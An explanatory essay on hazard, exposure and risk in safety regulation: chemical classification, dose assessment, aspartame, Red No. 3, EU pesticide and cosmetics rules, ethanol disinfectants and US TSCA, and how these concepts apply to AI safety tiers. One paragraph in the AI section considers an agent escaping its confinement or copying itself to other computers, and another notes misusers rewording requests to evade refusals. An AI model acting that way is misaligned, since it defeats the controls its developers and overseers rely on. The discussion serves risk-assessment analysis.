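# Hazard-based and risk-based tiers in AI safety frameworks, and the role of exposure assessment

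## What is the difference between a hazard, an exposure and a risk?

Hazard-based and risk-based tiers are two ways of grading dangerous things so that stricter rules apply to the worse ones. Regulators have long graded chemicals, food additives and machines this way. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now grade their models too, and legislators have begun to grade AI systems by law. An assessor can assign a hazard-based tier knowing only what the thing can do. To assign a risk-based tier, the assessor must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, given the people the thing reaches and the protections around them.

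A hazard is a property, substance or capability that can cause harm, whether or not anyone comes near it. Exposure is contact with the hazard, described by which people it reaches, by what route, in what amount and how often. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, under stated conditions of exposure. Drain cleaner is just as caustic in a locked cupboard as in an open bottle on the kitchen floor, but the risk to a toddler is higher with the open bottle because the child can reach it.

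### Definitions in standards and law

Much of the vocabulary of product safety comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft standards. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm".

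The guide has no separate entry for exposure. It includes exposure in probability, which depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event then occurs, and their chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. A risk estimate that ignores exposure therefore leaves out part of the probability.

The guide defines residual risk as the risk that remains after protective measures. Whether that risk is tolerable is a value judgement that depends on what society currently accepts in a given context. Because no product is free of residual risk, the guide discourages the word "safe", which the public tends to hear as protection from every hazard, and prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". It also ranks the ways of reducing risk. Designers should first try to remove or reduce the hazard through the design itself, then add guards, such as a cover over a saw blade, which leave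 the hazard itself unchanged. They should rely on instructions only after that, because guards fail and users ignore instructions.

*Article 3* of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives the same formula for risk at point 2. The article defines 68 terms for the Act, but hazard and exposure are not among them.

Usage elsewhere is less settled. In French, *risque* can also mean the potential source of harm, according to the entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms. The OECD uses "AI hazard" for an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, which is closer to a near miss than to a property of a model. By contrast, a model that can write malware is a hazard in the engineers' sense as soon as its training ends, even if nobody uses it.

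Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, complained in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI researchers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although "threat" is properly a security term for an event that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. In her example of the difference between a hazard and a risk, the hazard is that a language model produces biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. The risk is that hazard combined with its severity ("critical", because people could suffer physical or mental injury) and its likelihood, which she put between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. These figures illustrate the format and do not come from measurement.

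### The four steps of risk assessment

Toxicologists have a fuller procedure for getting from a hazard to a risk. A committee of the US National Research Council set it out in a 1983 report, soon nicknamed the "Red Book". The report's opening chapter, the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, dealt mainly with cancer and the four federal agencies responsible for the environment, food and drugs, workplaces and consumer products. The committee found no standard definitions in use. It proposed separating risk assessment, the description of possible harm and its uncertainties, from risk management, in which an agency weighs that description against costs and politics and decides what to do. It divided risk assessment into four steps.

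In hazard identification, assessors determine whether exposure to an agent can raise the incidence of a health condition such as cancer or birth defects. They use human population studies, animal experiments, short laboratory tests and the agent's chemical resemblance to known carcinogens. In theory the answer is yes or no, but human data are seldom definitive, so assessors often ask a narrower question instead, such as whether the agent causes cancer in test animals.

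Dose-response assessment estimates how incidence changes with the dose, but its estimates are less reliable than they may sound. Laboratories at the time typically gave one group of animals the highest dose they could tolerate, gave a second group half as much and left a control group untreated. High doses make an effect easier to detect, but the results are harder to apply to people who take in far less. The largest experiment on record used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%, while regulators often worry about risks as small as 1 in 100,000. Below the tested doses, regulators have to rely on a mathematical curve, and their estimates can depend heavily on which curve they choose. The committee showed this by drawing five curves through the results of one experiment on mice. All five fit the data about equally well but diverged substantially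 at the low doses that interested regulators.

Exposure assessment covers the intensity, frequency and duration of human contact with the agent. The contact can be hypothetical, as with a chemical that nobody has released yet. The most complete assessments also cover the route and schedule of contact, the size and make-up of the population, and the uncertainty in every estimate. Exposure depends a good deal on habits, since someone who uses a solvent in a small, badly ventilated room breathes in far more of it than someone who uses it outdoors. Some groups, such as pregnant women and the very young, may be more susceptible. Exposures can also compound each other, as with asbestos and cigarette smoke, which together cause much more cancer than their separate effects would suggest.

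Risk characterisation combines the dose-response and exposure results to estimate how often the health effect will occur under each condition of exposure. The committee thought this step added no new science, though assessors still use judgement when they pool groups that differ in sensitivity.

An assessment does not have to include all four steps. The committee wrote that it may stop at hazard identification if assessors find no adverse effect, or if an agency chooses to regulate without further analysis, for policy reasons or because a statute requires it. An agency that sorts substances by hazard identification alone is using hazard-based tiers, and the committee treated this as a legitimate option.

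### Calculating a dose

For substances that people swallow, exposure assessors have a standard equation. *Exposure Assessment Tools by Routes*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), has it in this form:

ADD = (C × IR × EF × ED) ÷ (BW × AT)

ADD is the average daily dose, in milligrams of the substance per kilogram of body weight per day. The other terms are:

- C, the concentration of the substance in the water, food or soil, for example in milligrams per litre
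- IR, the intake rate, or how much of that water, food or soil a person takes in per day
- EF, the exposure frequency, in days per year
- ED, the exposure duration, in years
- BW, the person's body weight, in kilograms
- AT, the averaging time, in days

Averaging time is the period over which assessors spread the intake. For harms other than cancer, it is the period of exposure. For cancer, it is a lifetime, which the University of Texas' *Exposure Assessment* counts as 70 years of 365 days, so that the result is a share of a cumulative lifetime dose.

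Suppose, with invented figures, that a well contains 0.01 mg of a solvent per litre, and that a 70 kg adult drinks 2 litres from it a day, 350 days a year, for 30 years. The adult takes in 210 mg of the solvent in total. The average daily dose is about 0.00027 mg per kg of body weight over 30 years (10,950 days), or about 0.00012 mg per kg over 70 years (25,550 days).

The equation doesn't account for the solvent's toxicity, so table salt at the same concentration would give the same dose. Assessors learn about risk only when they compare the dose with the dose-response results.

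The equation also gives only a potential dose, the amount that enters the mouth, and the body may absorb less. The EPA uses "exposure" for contact at the outer boundary of the body and "dose" for the amount that gets inside in a form the body can take up.

### Aspartame in July 2023

On 14 July 2023, two bodies linked to the World Health Organization (WHO) published findings on aspartame, an artificial sweetener common in diet drinks since the 1980s (joint press release, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released*, 2023). The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which grades the strength of evidence that an agent can cause cancer, listed aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), run by WHO and the UN's food agency, kept the acceptable daily intake for aspartame at up to 40 mg per kg of body weight.

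According to IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023), IARC's working group had three usable studies of aspartame and liver cancer in people. All three used consumption of artificially sweetened drinks as a proxy for aspartame intake. The studies found a positive association with liver cancer, either overall or in important subgroups, but the working group could not rule out chance, bias or confounding by other differences between people who drink diet soda and people who do not. It judged the evidence from animals and biological mechanisms to be limited as well. The listing does not include an estimate of how much aspartame it would take to cause cancer, and two agents in the same IARC group can carry very different risks at typical exposures.

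JECFA based its limit on a feeding study in which rats ate aspartame for 104 weeks and showed no adverse effect even at the highest dose tested, 4,000 mg per kg of body weight per day. The committee divided that dose by 100 to allow for uncertainty, which gave a limit of 40 mg per kg per day. JECFA's *Summary and Conclusions* (2023) reports the committee's first assessment of how much aspartame people consume. Its estimates for heavy consumers were 12 mg per kg per day for adults and 20 for children. Both are below the limit, so the committee concluded that aspartame in the diet "does not pose a health concern".

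For a 70 kg adult, the limit is 70 × 40 = 2,800 mg a day. An adult who gets no aspartame from anything else would reach it with 14 cans of a diet drink containing 200 mg per can, or a little over 9 cans of one containing 300 mg. The limit is proportional to body weight, so a 20 kg child reaches it at 800 mg, which is 4 of the weaker cans or fewer than 3 of the stronger.

The two findings do not conflict, because IARC's is a hazard identification that does not apply to any particular intake, whereas JECFA's concerns the intakes found in real diets. Even if there is some evidence that a substance can cause cancer, there may be no good reason to expect cancer from drinking a can a day.

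JECFA and IARC also disagreed about how strong the evidence was that aspartame causes cancer. JECFA reviewed that evidence itself and called the human data "not convincing", where IARC had called them "limited". It set aside the animal studies with positive results, partly because the experimenters had let most of the animals live out their natural lives, and cancer becomes more common with age in any case. JECFA's *Evaluation of certain food additives* (2023) explains that the gut breaks aspartame down completely into three substances that ordinary foods also release, so none of the sweetener itself enters the bloodstream. The 40 mg limit is therefore not a safe dose of an agreed carcinogen. The US Food and Drug Administration went further and disputed IARC's listing outright, as Good Morning America reported, but that dispute was about the evidence for the hazard rather than the difference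 between hazard and risk.

JECFA's limit could still be wrong even though it doesn't contradict IARC's listing. The joint summary mentions a French study of about 100,000 people that found statistical associations between aspartame and ill health at intakes 20 or 40 times below the limit. If aspartame caused those cases, 40 mg per kg is far too high. The campaign group foodwatch (2025) called JECFA's assessment biased and accused the committee of dismissing critical research and of having ties to industry; IARC and JECFA had described all the experts as free of conflicts of interest. JECFA's conclusion depends on a dose-response judgement and an intake estimate, and critics can dispute either one without disputing IARC's listing.

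### Carrying the terms over to AI

For an AI model, the hazard is a capability, such as the ability to guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, or a propensity (a tendency to behave harmfully), such as deceiving users. AI developers' "capability thresholds" are levels of dangerous capability at which they call for stronger safeguards. Exposure depends on who has access to the model, what they use it for, which people or systems they could target with it, and what safeguards are in place. Keeping a model inside the company reduces exposure without changing the model's capability. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it and try to remove the safeguards.

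How a system is used matters as much in law as in engineering. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) argued in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* that identifying a system's legal risks requires examining the scenarios in which people might deploy it, from broad ones such as law enforcement to specific ones such as facial recognition or the evaluation of evidence. General-purpose models have so many of these scenarios that Khlaaf considers their risk intractable to evaluate until someone defines the conditions a model is meant for, as developers of automated vehicles already do.

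The most obvious limit of the comparison with chemicals is that misuse requires a human actor, whereas a solvent evaporates at the same rate whoever owns it. A model's ability to write malware may harm nobody until someone with a motive uses it, and that person can respond to a refusal by rewording the request or switching to another model. An estimate of exposure therefore has to include people's intentions and how they adapt, and the intake equation has no term for either. Guide 51 does cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but its examples of users are children, the elderly and people with disabilities, rather than people who intend harm.

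Models also have no simple measure of dose. The number of queries is a poor one, since a single correct answer to someone who intends harm can do far more damage than a million requests for recipes. Averaging that answer over a lifetime would be meaningless. The idea of dose may fit slower harms better. If long conversations with a chatbot made some people unhealthily dependent on it, hours of use per week might serve as a measure of dose, much as milligrams do for a chemical.

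Hazard and exposure are harder to separate for an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps with software tools, because it can create its own exposure. Toxicologists can assess a chemical's potency separately from the route by which it reaches people. An agent able to find a flaw in its confinement, or to copy itself to another computer, could reach people and machines that its developer never meant to connect it to. Infectious disease is perhaps a closer comparison, since a virus multiplies in one host and spreads to the next. The same capability in such an agent raises both the hazard and the exposure, so an assessor who estimates exposure from the list of authorised users will underestimate it.

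## What happens when chemicals law acts on hazard alone?

Chemicals regulators have used hazard-based tiers for decades, usually in two stages. Scientists first categorize a substance by the harm it can cause. A separate law then attaches a consequence to the category, such as a label or a ban. Even when the category is based on hazard alone, the law can include an exception that takes exposure into account. The breadth of that exception explains much of what has happened to food dyes, pesticides and hand gel.

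### What a listing establishes

IARC, the cancer agency that listed aspartame in 2023, sorts agents into four groups by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Group 1 agents are "carcinogenic to humans", Group 2A agents probably are, and Group 2B agents possibly are. For Group 3 agents, the evidence is too weak to classify them. The groups do not reflect potency, which is how much cancer a given amount causes.

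IARC's groups rank the strength of the evidence that something causes cancer, and were not designed to show how much cancer it causes. In October 2015 an IARC working group put processed meat in Group 1, which already included tobacco smoke and asbestos. The group estimated that every 50 g eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. If 5 in 100 people would otherwise develop the disease, that makes roughly 6 in 100. Smokers develop lung cancer at roughly 15 to 30 times the rate of non-smokers. When IARC announced the listing, the WHO cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about 1 million from tobacco, roughly thirty times as many.

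The EU classifies chemicals under its own 2008 Classification, Labelling and Packaging (CLP) Regulation. Its cancer categories also reflect the strength of the evidence: Category 1A is for known human carcinogens, 1B for presumed ones (mostly on animal evidence) and 2 for suspected ones. A committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) gives a scientific opinion on each proposal, and the European Commission writes the result into law. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, BfR (2026), points out that the classification does not consider whether a substance's intended use carries any health risk.

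Some hazard tiers do reflect potency. CLP sorts acute poisons by the dose expected to kill half of a group of test animals. For swallowed substances, a dose of 5 mg per kg of body weight or less falls in Category 1, and one between 300 and 2,000 mg per kg falls in Category 4. These tiers are still hazard-based because they don't depend on how much anyone is likely to swallow. But they give a reader much more information about the possible harm than a cancer category does, so readers need to check whether a given hazard tier reflects potency.

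### Titanium dioxide and the meaning of "intrinsic"

CLP classification is based on a substance's intrinsic properties, and a long dispute over titanium dioxide concerned what that phrase excludes. Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and sunscreen. In 2016 France proposed that the EU classify it as carcinogenic when inhaled. ECHA's committee agreed in 2017 on the weaker Category 2, and the Commission adopted that classification in 2019 for powders containing at least 1% particles 10 micrometres across or smaller.

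The key evidence was a 1995 experiment in which rats that breathed the dust developed lung tumours. Rats that inhale enough of it can no longer clear it from their lungs, the overloaded lungs become inflamed, and tumours may follow. ECHA's committee had acknowledged that this was not intrinsic toxicity in the classical sense, because the deposited particles do the damage, rather than the dissolved chemical.

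Manufacturers and suppliers sued, and in November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification on two grounds. One was an error in how the committee assessed the rat experiment. The committee used the density of single particles to calculate how badly the dust had overloaded the rats' lungs, but the particles had clumped together, and loose clumps take up more room than the same weight of separate particles. The committee therefore underestimated both the overload and the reasons to doubt that the result was usable.

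The other ground was the meaning of "intrinsic", which the judges read literally as covering only properties that a substance has in and of itself. They held that a danger did not qualify if it arose only with particles of a certain size, in a certain physical state and in a quantity large enough to overload the lungs. France and the Commission appealed. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on the basis of how the experiment had been handled, so the General Court's reading of "intrinsic" has not been overturned, but it did not decide the final appeal.

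That account is harder to apply than it looks, because every poison is harmful only at a sufficient dose. The most sensible reading is that it distinguishes harm caused by the substance's own chemistry from harm that would follow from breathing too much of almost any poorly soluble dust. On that reading, lung overload is a matter of exposure. But particle size is a property of the powder as sold, and a regulator could reasonably count it as part of the hazard, so the border between hazard and exposure is partly a legal choice, even for a simple white pigment.

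### How a listing becomes a ban

The Delaney clause in US food law is the strictest well-known rule that ties a ban to a hazard finding. Congress passed it for food additives in 1958 and extended it to colour additives in 1960. It prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from treating an additive as safe if tests show that it causes cancer in humans or animals. The clause has no exception for small doses.

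In the 1980s, the FDA tried to create an exception for very small cancer risks. It approved two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in laboratory animals because it estimated that the lifetime risk to users was at most 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that the risks were tiny but ruled that Congress had not allowed the FDA to make an exception for them.

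More recently, the FDA applied the clause to Red No. 3, a cherry-coloured dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines. Two studies had found thyroid tumours in male rats that ate large amounts of it. In 1990 the FDA ended the dye's use in cosmetics and in medicines applied to the skin, but still allowed it in food and swallowed medicines. Campaign groups petitioned the agency in 2022 to apply the clause to those uses too, and in January 2025 the FDA revoked its permission for them. Food makers have until January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug makers until January 2028.

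When it announced the ban, the FDA said that the hormonal process behind the rats' tumours does not occur in humans, and that people typically consume much less of the dye than the rats did. Once the agency accepted the rat studies, the law required it to ban the dye, even though it said the evidence did not show a danger to people at ordinary intakes. The ban is easily misread as official confirmation that the dye gives people cancer.

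Congress has twice intervened when the clause threatened something people valued. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, after tests found bladder tumours in rats. Congress suspended the ban within months and kept renewing the suspension. Scientists later concluded that the rats' tumours arose through a process that does not apply to humans. In 2000 the federal government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens.

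The other retreat concerned pesticide residues in processed food. In 1987 a National Research Council committee pointed out that the clause could keep out a new pesticide that posed a very small cancer risk while farmers went on using older, more dangerous ones that had been approved before anyone tested them properly. The committee called this the Delaney paradox. A strict hazard rule for new pesticides could therefore leave people at greater overall risk. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the clause and replaced the ban with a standard of "reasonable certainty" of no harm, which requires an estimate of people's combined exposure.

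#### Pesticides in the EU

In 2009, the EU adopted "cut-off criteria" for the active substances in pesticides. If a substance belongs in CLP Category 1A or 1B for causing genetic mutations, the Commission cannot approve it. If it belongs in those categories for cancer or for harm to reproduction, or if it disrupts human hormones, the Commission can approve it only where people's exposure is negligible.

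The "negligible exposure" exception covers only products that are used in closed systems, or in other conditions that rule out human contact, and that leave residues in food below a very low default limit (0.01 mg per kg for most foods). An applicant cannot qualify by calculating that farm workers would receive a thousandth of a harmful dose, because the workers would still come into contact with the product. A separate, temporary exemption exists for some substances that farmers need to control a serious danger to crops.

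An IARC listing does not trigger the criteria. IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen in 2015, but ECHA's committee concluded in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify a cancer classification under CLP. Although both bodies assessed the same hazard, only ECHA's conclusion carried legal force. The Commission renewed glyphosate's approval in 2023 for ten years.

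An automatic rule also doesn't guarantee a quick ban, because officials still have to agree that a substance meets the criteria and then vote. PAN Europe's *More delay in EU's protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026) reports that EU meetings on pesticides had been at a standstill for more than a year when officials finally banned buprofezin, an insecticide that disrupts hormones, at the end of September 2026. PAN Europe is a campaign group that wants faster bans, and "standstill" is its own description, but its complaint still suggests that hazard rules can be slow to take effect.

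#### Cosmetics and the 2026 changes

EU cosmetics law bans carcinogens, mutagens and substances toxic to reproduction (CMR substances) once the EU has classified them, but it allows exemptions. A Category 2 substance can stay if the EU's scientific committee on consumer safety finds its use in cosmetics safe. A Category 1A or 1B substance must also meet other conditions, including a lack of suitable alternatives. Exposure matters at the exemption stage, when the committee looks at how much of a product people use and where they apply it.

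In 2026 EU lawmakers revised these rules in the Omnibus VI package. The Commission had wanted to judge CMR substances by route of exposure, which could have allowed a substance that causes cancer only when swallowed or inhaled to stay in skin cream. Lawmakers dropped the idea, as Personal Care Insights' *EU locks in CMR grace periods for cosmetics under Omnibus VI* reported, and the ban still applies however people use the product.

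Under the old rules, companies had to withdraw products as soon as a ban took effect. The new rules give them grace periods that depend on what happens to a request for an exemption, which a company must make within three months of the classification taking effect.

| Situation | Time to stop supplying the product | Time until nobody may sell it |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption refused because the use is unsafe | 3 months | 9 months |
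| No exemption requested | 6 months | 12 months |
| Use judged safe, but exemption refused because alternatives exist | 2 years | 3 years |

The hazard category therefore still triggers the ban, but how quickly products must be withdrawn now depends partly on a risk assessment. Companies that make no request get grace periods half as long as those the Commission had proposed, according to Personal Care Insights' *Omnibus VI vote grants cosmetic companies grace periods for CMR withdrawals*. The European Parliament approved the text on 22 October 2026 by 477 votes to 59, with 41 abstentions.

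The Left group in the Parliament called the package a gift to the chemical industry and objected that carcinogens could stay in toothpaste or lipstick for up to three more years without a warning. The three-year period applies only where scientists have judged the use safe. The objection is therefore strongest against the shorter periods, during which shops can keep selling products that the scientists have found unsafe or have not assessed for an exemption. National governments approved the package in November, and The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* reported that the EU was due to publish the law before the end of the year.

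### The ethanol case

Ethanol is the alcohol in wine and beer and the active ingredient in many hand gels. Its review as a disinfectant shows what can happen when a substance has a well-established hazard but people absorb very little of it in the use under review.

Disinfectants fall under the EU's Biocidal Products Regulation, which has exclusion criteria much like those for pesticides. A substance in CLP Category 1A or 1B for cancer, mutations or reproductive harm should not be approved. The regulation allows exceptions if the risk from exposure is negligible, the substance is essential against a serious danger to health, or a ban would harm society out of proportion to the risk.

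On 10 October 2025 an ECHA working group produced an internal paper that flagged ethanol as a possible carcinogen and reproductive hazard and suggested replacing it in cleaning products and disinfectants. Particle.news' *EU Weighs Carcinogen Label for Ethanol in Disinfectants After ECHA Advice* also reported ECHA's response that it had decided nothing, and that ethanol could still be approved for particular uses if exposure proved safe or no suitable alternative existed.

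The full committee met in late November but could not agree on an opinion about ethanol's hazards or the alternatives. EU Chemicals Platform's *ECHA's opinion on ethanol postponed to 2026* (2025) gave May as the earliest expected date for one. The day after the postponement was announced, BfR opened a symposium in Berlin on whether the EU should assess chemicals by hazard or by risk, and used ethanol as its leading example.

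According to BfR's *Gefahr oder Risiko als Maßstab?* (2025), the evidence that ethanol causes cancer and harms unborn children concerns people who drink it. Someone who cleans their hands with it in a hospital takes in an extremely small amount. Banning ethanol hand gel would barely reduce people's exposure, because alcoholic drinks, which deliver by far the larger dose, would stay on sale. Infections in hospitals, care homes and doctors' surgeries would probably increase. BfR expected similar problems on farms and in food factories, where substitutes might cost more or not exist.

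The committee reached an opinion in February 2026, sooner than expected. It found ethanol safe in hand washes and general disinfectants but did not decide whether ethanol is a carcinogen or toxic to reproduction, as Chemistry World's *Compromise on ethanol hand gels and disinfectants should head off showdown* reported. The compromise was workable because the hazard evidence came from drinking alcohol, so the committee could judge the exposure from disinfectants without first classifying ethanol, and no automatic exclusion applied.

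The approval becomes binding only after a committee of national representatives votes and the Commission adopts an implementing act. If the Commission refuses, companies will have to withdraw their products over a transition period, according to H2 Compliance, a regulatory consultancy. Another consultancy, CIRS Group, said the Commission's final approval was still to come and advised makers of ethanol products to start preparing their applications.

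The question of ethanol's hazard class could also come up again under CLP. H2 Compliance mentions a separate classification of ethanol there as a Category 2 reproductive hazard, meaning that experts suspect it of harming the unborn child. Category 2 would not trigger the exclusion rule for disinfectants, which begins at 1B. It would trigger the cosmetics ban unless the scientific committee for cosmetics found the use safe, and ethanol is the main ingredient of most perfumes. The same classification can therefore have no automatic effect on hand gel but leave perfume makers needing an exemption.

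BfR draws a harsher conclusion from the episode. Its biocide expert Vera Ritz says that, after more than ten years, the cut-off criteria have sometimes had the opposite of their intended protective effect. The institute calls them all-or-nothing and warns that iodine, another disinfectant, could face the same problem because too much of it disturbs the thyroid. If the EU classified ethanol as harmful through breast milk, breastfeeding women in medical jobs could be barred from working.

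These are forecasts, and the ethanol case has so far gone better than they suggest. The regulation had exceptions, the committee examined the actual use, and hand gel stayed on the market. But the process had drawbacks, including months of public alarm over a product that hospitals depend on. Ritz considers the outcome still open.

### The dispute over the generic risk approach

Supporters of hazard-based rules take exposure into account by assuming that it will occur. Under their preferred method, which the EU calls the generic risk approach, regulators restrict the most harmful classes of substance, such as carcinogens, across widely used products. The alternative is a specific risk assessment, in which officials estimate the exposure from each use and compare it with a level they consider safe. EU law already allows the generic approach for carcinogens, mutagens and substances toxic to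 reproduction in consumer products. In 2020 the European Commission proposed extending it to other classes, including substances that disrupt hormones or persist in the environment.

The main published defence of acting on hazard alone comes from ChemSec, a Swedish non-profit that campaigns against hazardous chemicals. Its *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* argues mainly that officials often cannot calculate exposure. They would need to follow a substance from the factory through years of consumer use to the waste dump, and they do not know everywhere companies use it. People also encounter many chemicals at once, and the combined effect can be worse than that of any single one. An exposure estimate for one product can look reassuring even though the same substance reaches people from a dozen others.

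This argument for the generic approach is strongest where exposure is widespread and hard to trace. For example, nobody can add up every source of a plasticiser found in flooring, toys, cables and food packaging with much confidence. The argument is weak for the alcohol that a nurse absorbs from hand gel, because researchers can measure it. ChemSec itself accepts that specific assessments might be useful in a sealed-off setting where all the routes of exposure are known.

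ChemSec also argues that many of the worst substances have no safe dose. Some carcinogens may cause harm at any level, and some hormone disruptors can have effects at low doses that tests at high doses fail to predict. If that is right, a regulator cannot set a limit and declare everything under it harmless. But exposure can still matter. Where the risk from a carcinogen rises in proportion to the dose, cutting the dose by a factor of a thousand cuts the risk by the same factor, and a regulator can still decide that some risks are too small to justify losing a useful product. ChemSec's argument is stronger for hormone disruptors, because a precise exposure estimate is of little help if nobody knows how the effects vary with dose at low levels.

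Bisphenol A, an ingredient of some hard plastics and can linings, is ChemSec's main example. In 2006 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kg of body weight. It cut this to 4 micrograms in 2015 and to 0.2 nanograms, which is 20,000 times lower, in 2023. EFSA concluded that people of all ages were already taking in too much. ChemSec argues that regulators should have banned the substance decades earlier because it was toxic and present in products such as baby bottles.

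Germany's risk assessment institute rejected EFSA's last step and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher, at 200 nanograms. That gap suggests that "safe levels" are much less certain than the precise figures imply, which is ChemSec's point. But it can also support the other side, because the experts disagreed about which effects in animals matter and how to interpret them, and an official deciding whether bisphenol A belongs in a "most harmful" class would face much the same questions. The EU has since banned bisphenol A in materials that touch food.

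ChemSec's *Explained* (2025) reports that between 2011 and 2022 the EU adopted an average of 2.5 restrictions a year through specific risk assessments under REACH, its main chemicals law. Officials had predicted 11 a year. The article also cites Commission estimates that continuing with specific assessments would cost authorities and companies €5 billion to €6.3 billion over 30 years, compared with €900 million for restricting carcinogenic, mutagenic or reprotoxic (CMR) substances generically.

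The two cost figures may not cover the same work. As ChemSec presents them, the larger is for specific assessment as the main way of restricting chemicals, while the smaller is for CMR substances only. Neither includes what society loses when a useful product disappears. ChemSec would reply, with some justification, that they also omit the benefits to health. It puts the health-related costs of hormone disruptors at €46 billion to €288 billion a year, and the wide range shows how uncertain the total is.

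ChemSec has better evidence on how companies behave, citing ECHA's finding that they often begin looking for substitutes as soon as a substance appears on an official hazard list, well before any exposure assessment or legal deadline. A hazard tier can thus change behavior without a ban. The risk is that companies switch to something less studied and no safer, which chemists call a regrettable substitution. ChemSec thinks restricting whole classes of harmful substances would prevent this, but that would work only if someone had tested the substitute and put it in the right class.

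BfR argues mainly that rules that ignore dose can take away useful products and leave people no safer. It concludes that the EU should use risk-based methods in its plan to assess each substance once for all its laws. Ethanol is a persuasive example because so much is known about how people are exposed to it. BfR also compares a hazardous substance to a stone, which endangers people only when somebody throws it, and asks whether the law should regulate the stone or the throwing. The comparison is less persuasive for a substance that leaks out of thousands of products without anybody deliberately releasing it.

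ChemSec claims that the EU has never acted too early or too forcefully on a harmful chemical. Titanium dioxide may be a counterexample, because the courts annulled its classification after suppliers had been required to label the powder for years. ChemSec could correctly answer that an annulment for mishandled evidence does not prove the dust harmless. But by that reasoning no annulment could count against ChemSec's claim, so the claim is weak evidence.

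### Does estimating exposure cause the delay?

The United States is a test of ChemSec's argument about speed, because its main law on industrial chemicals has always required regulators to judge risk. Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976 and let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without a safety review. To restrict one, the EPA had to show an "unreasonable risk", weigh the costs and choose the least burdensome remedy.

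Asbestos became the test case when the EPA, after ten years of preparation, banned most products containing it in 1989. Two years later, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges faulted the agency for failing to show that less burdensome measures would not work, and for the way it had compared costs with lives saved, although nobody in the case seriously disputed that asbestos causes cancer. For the next quarter of a century, the EPA made almost no use of its power to ban existing chemicals. The EU banned the remaining uses of asbestos from 2005, apart from a narrow exception.

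The worst obstacle was the EPA's duty to prove that no less burdensome remedy would be enough. A legislature could impose the same duty on a regulator that acts on hazard alone, so this evidence supports ChemSec less than it first appears to. Congress removed that duty in 2016. Under the amended law, the EPA must decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs, which it considers only when choosing a remedy. The law also sets deadlines, normally about three years for the evaluation and two more for the rule.

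Regulation did speed up, though not by much. The EPA picked its first ten chemicals to evaluate in December 2016. It finished evaluating chrysotile, the only form of asbestos still imported, at the end of 2020, and banned it in March 2024. Rules on several solvents followed that year. Even with the most troublesome legal test gone, the EPA took more than seven years to ban a substance whose dangers doctors had known for generations. Estimating exposures use by use caused some of the delay, but so did litigation, a shortage of staff and two changes of administration.

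Hazard-based rules can also be slow. The FDA took 35 years to extend its 1990 decision on Red No. 3 to food, even though the relevant clause left it no discretion and required no exposure estimate. The dispute over titanium dioxide lasted nine years and never moved beyond its classification. When a listing automatically triggers a ban, companies have a strong reason to fight the listing. A hazard-based rule can therefore save officials the time needed to estimate exposure, but disputes over classification can take up some of the time saved. The record supports a modest version of ChemSec's claim: exposure assessment slows regulators down, especially for substances with many uses, but removing it does not ensure quick decisions.

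The US law also shows how much a risk finding can depend on an assumption about exposure. In 2020 the EPA found that methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, posed an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses it examined. In 2022 it raised the number to 52, after it stopped assuming that workers always wear suitable protective equipment.

Until the same revision, the EPA judged the safety of each use separately. It then began making a single finding that the chemical as a whole presents an unreasonable risk, and in 2024 it wrote this "whole chemical" approach into its general rule for evaluations. Industry groups object that a single finding stigmatises uses that pose no problem. Health and labour groups reply that workers may be exposed to the same chemical through several uses, so judging each use separately understates their total exposure.

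In September 2025, under a new administration, the EPA proposed to return to separate findings for each use and to take protective equipment into account again. The 2024 rule applies until a final replacement takes effect. The EPA reaches a "whole chemical" finding only after estimating exposure to the chemical, although the finding can look like a hazard label because it applies to the substance and not to any particular use.

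## How do other safety rules build exposure into their tiers?

Under EU chemicals law, officials assign a hazard category first and consider exposure mostly through exceptions. Some other safety rules require assessors to consider exposure before they assign a tier. These include US law on household products, the main safety standard for car electronics, and the guidance for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, later based its AI Safety Levels on the laboratory tiers.

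### Warning labels on household products

The Federal Hazardous Substances Act of 1960 determines which household products in the United States must carry a warning. According to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which enforces the act, a product needs the warning only if it meets two conditions. First, it must be hazardous, meaning toxic, corrosive, irritating, flammable, strongly allergenic or liable to build up pressure. The second condition brings in exposure, because it requires that the product be able to cause substantial injury or illness during "customary or reasonably foreseeable handling or use", which includes a child swallowing it.

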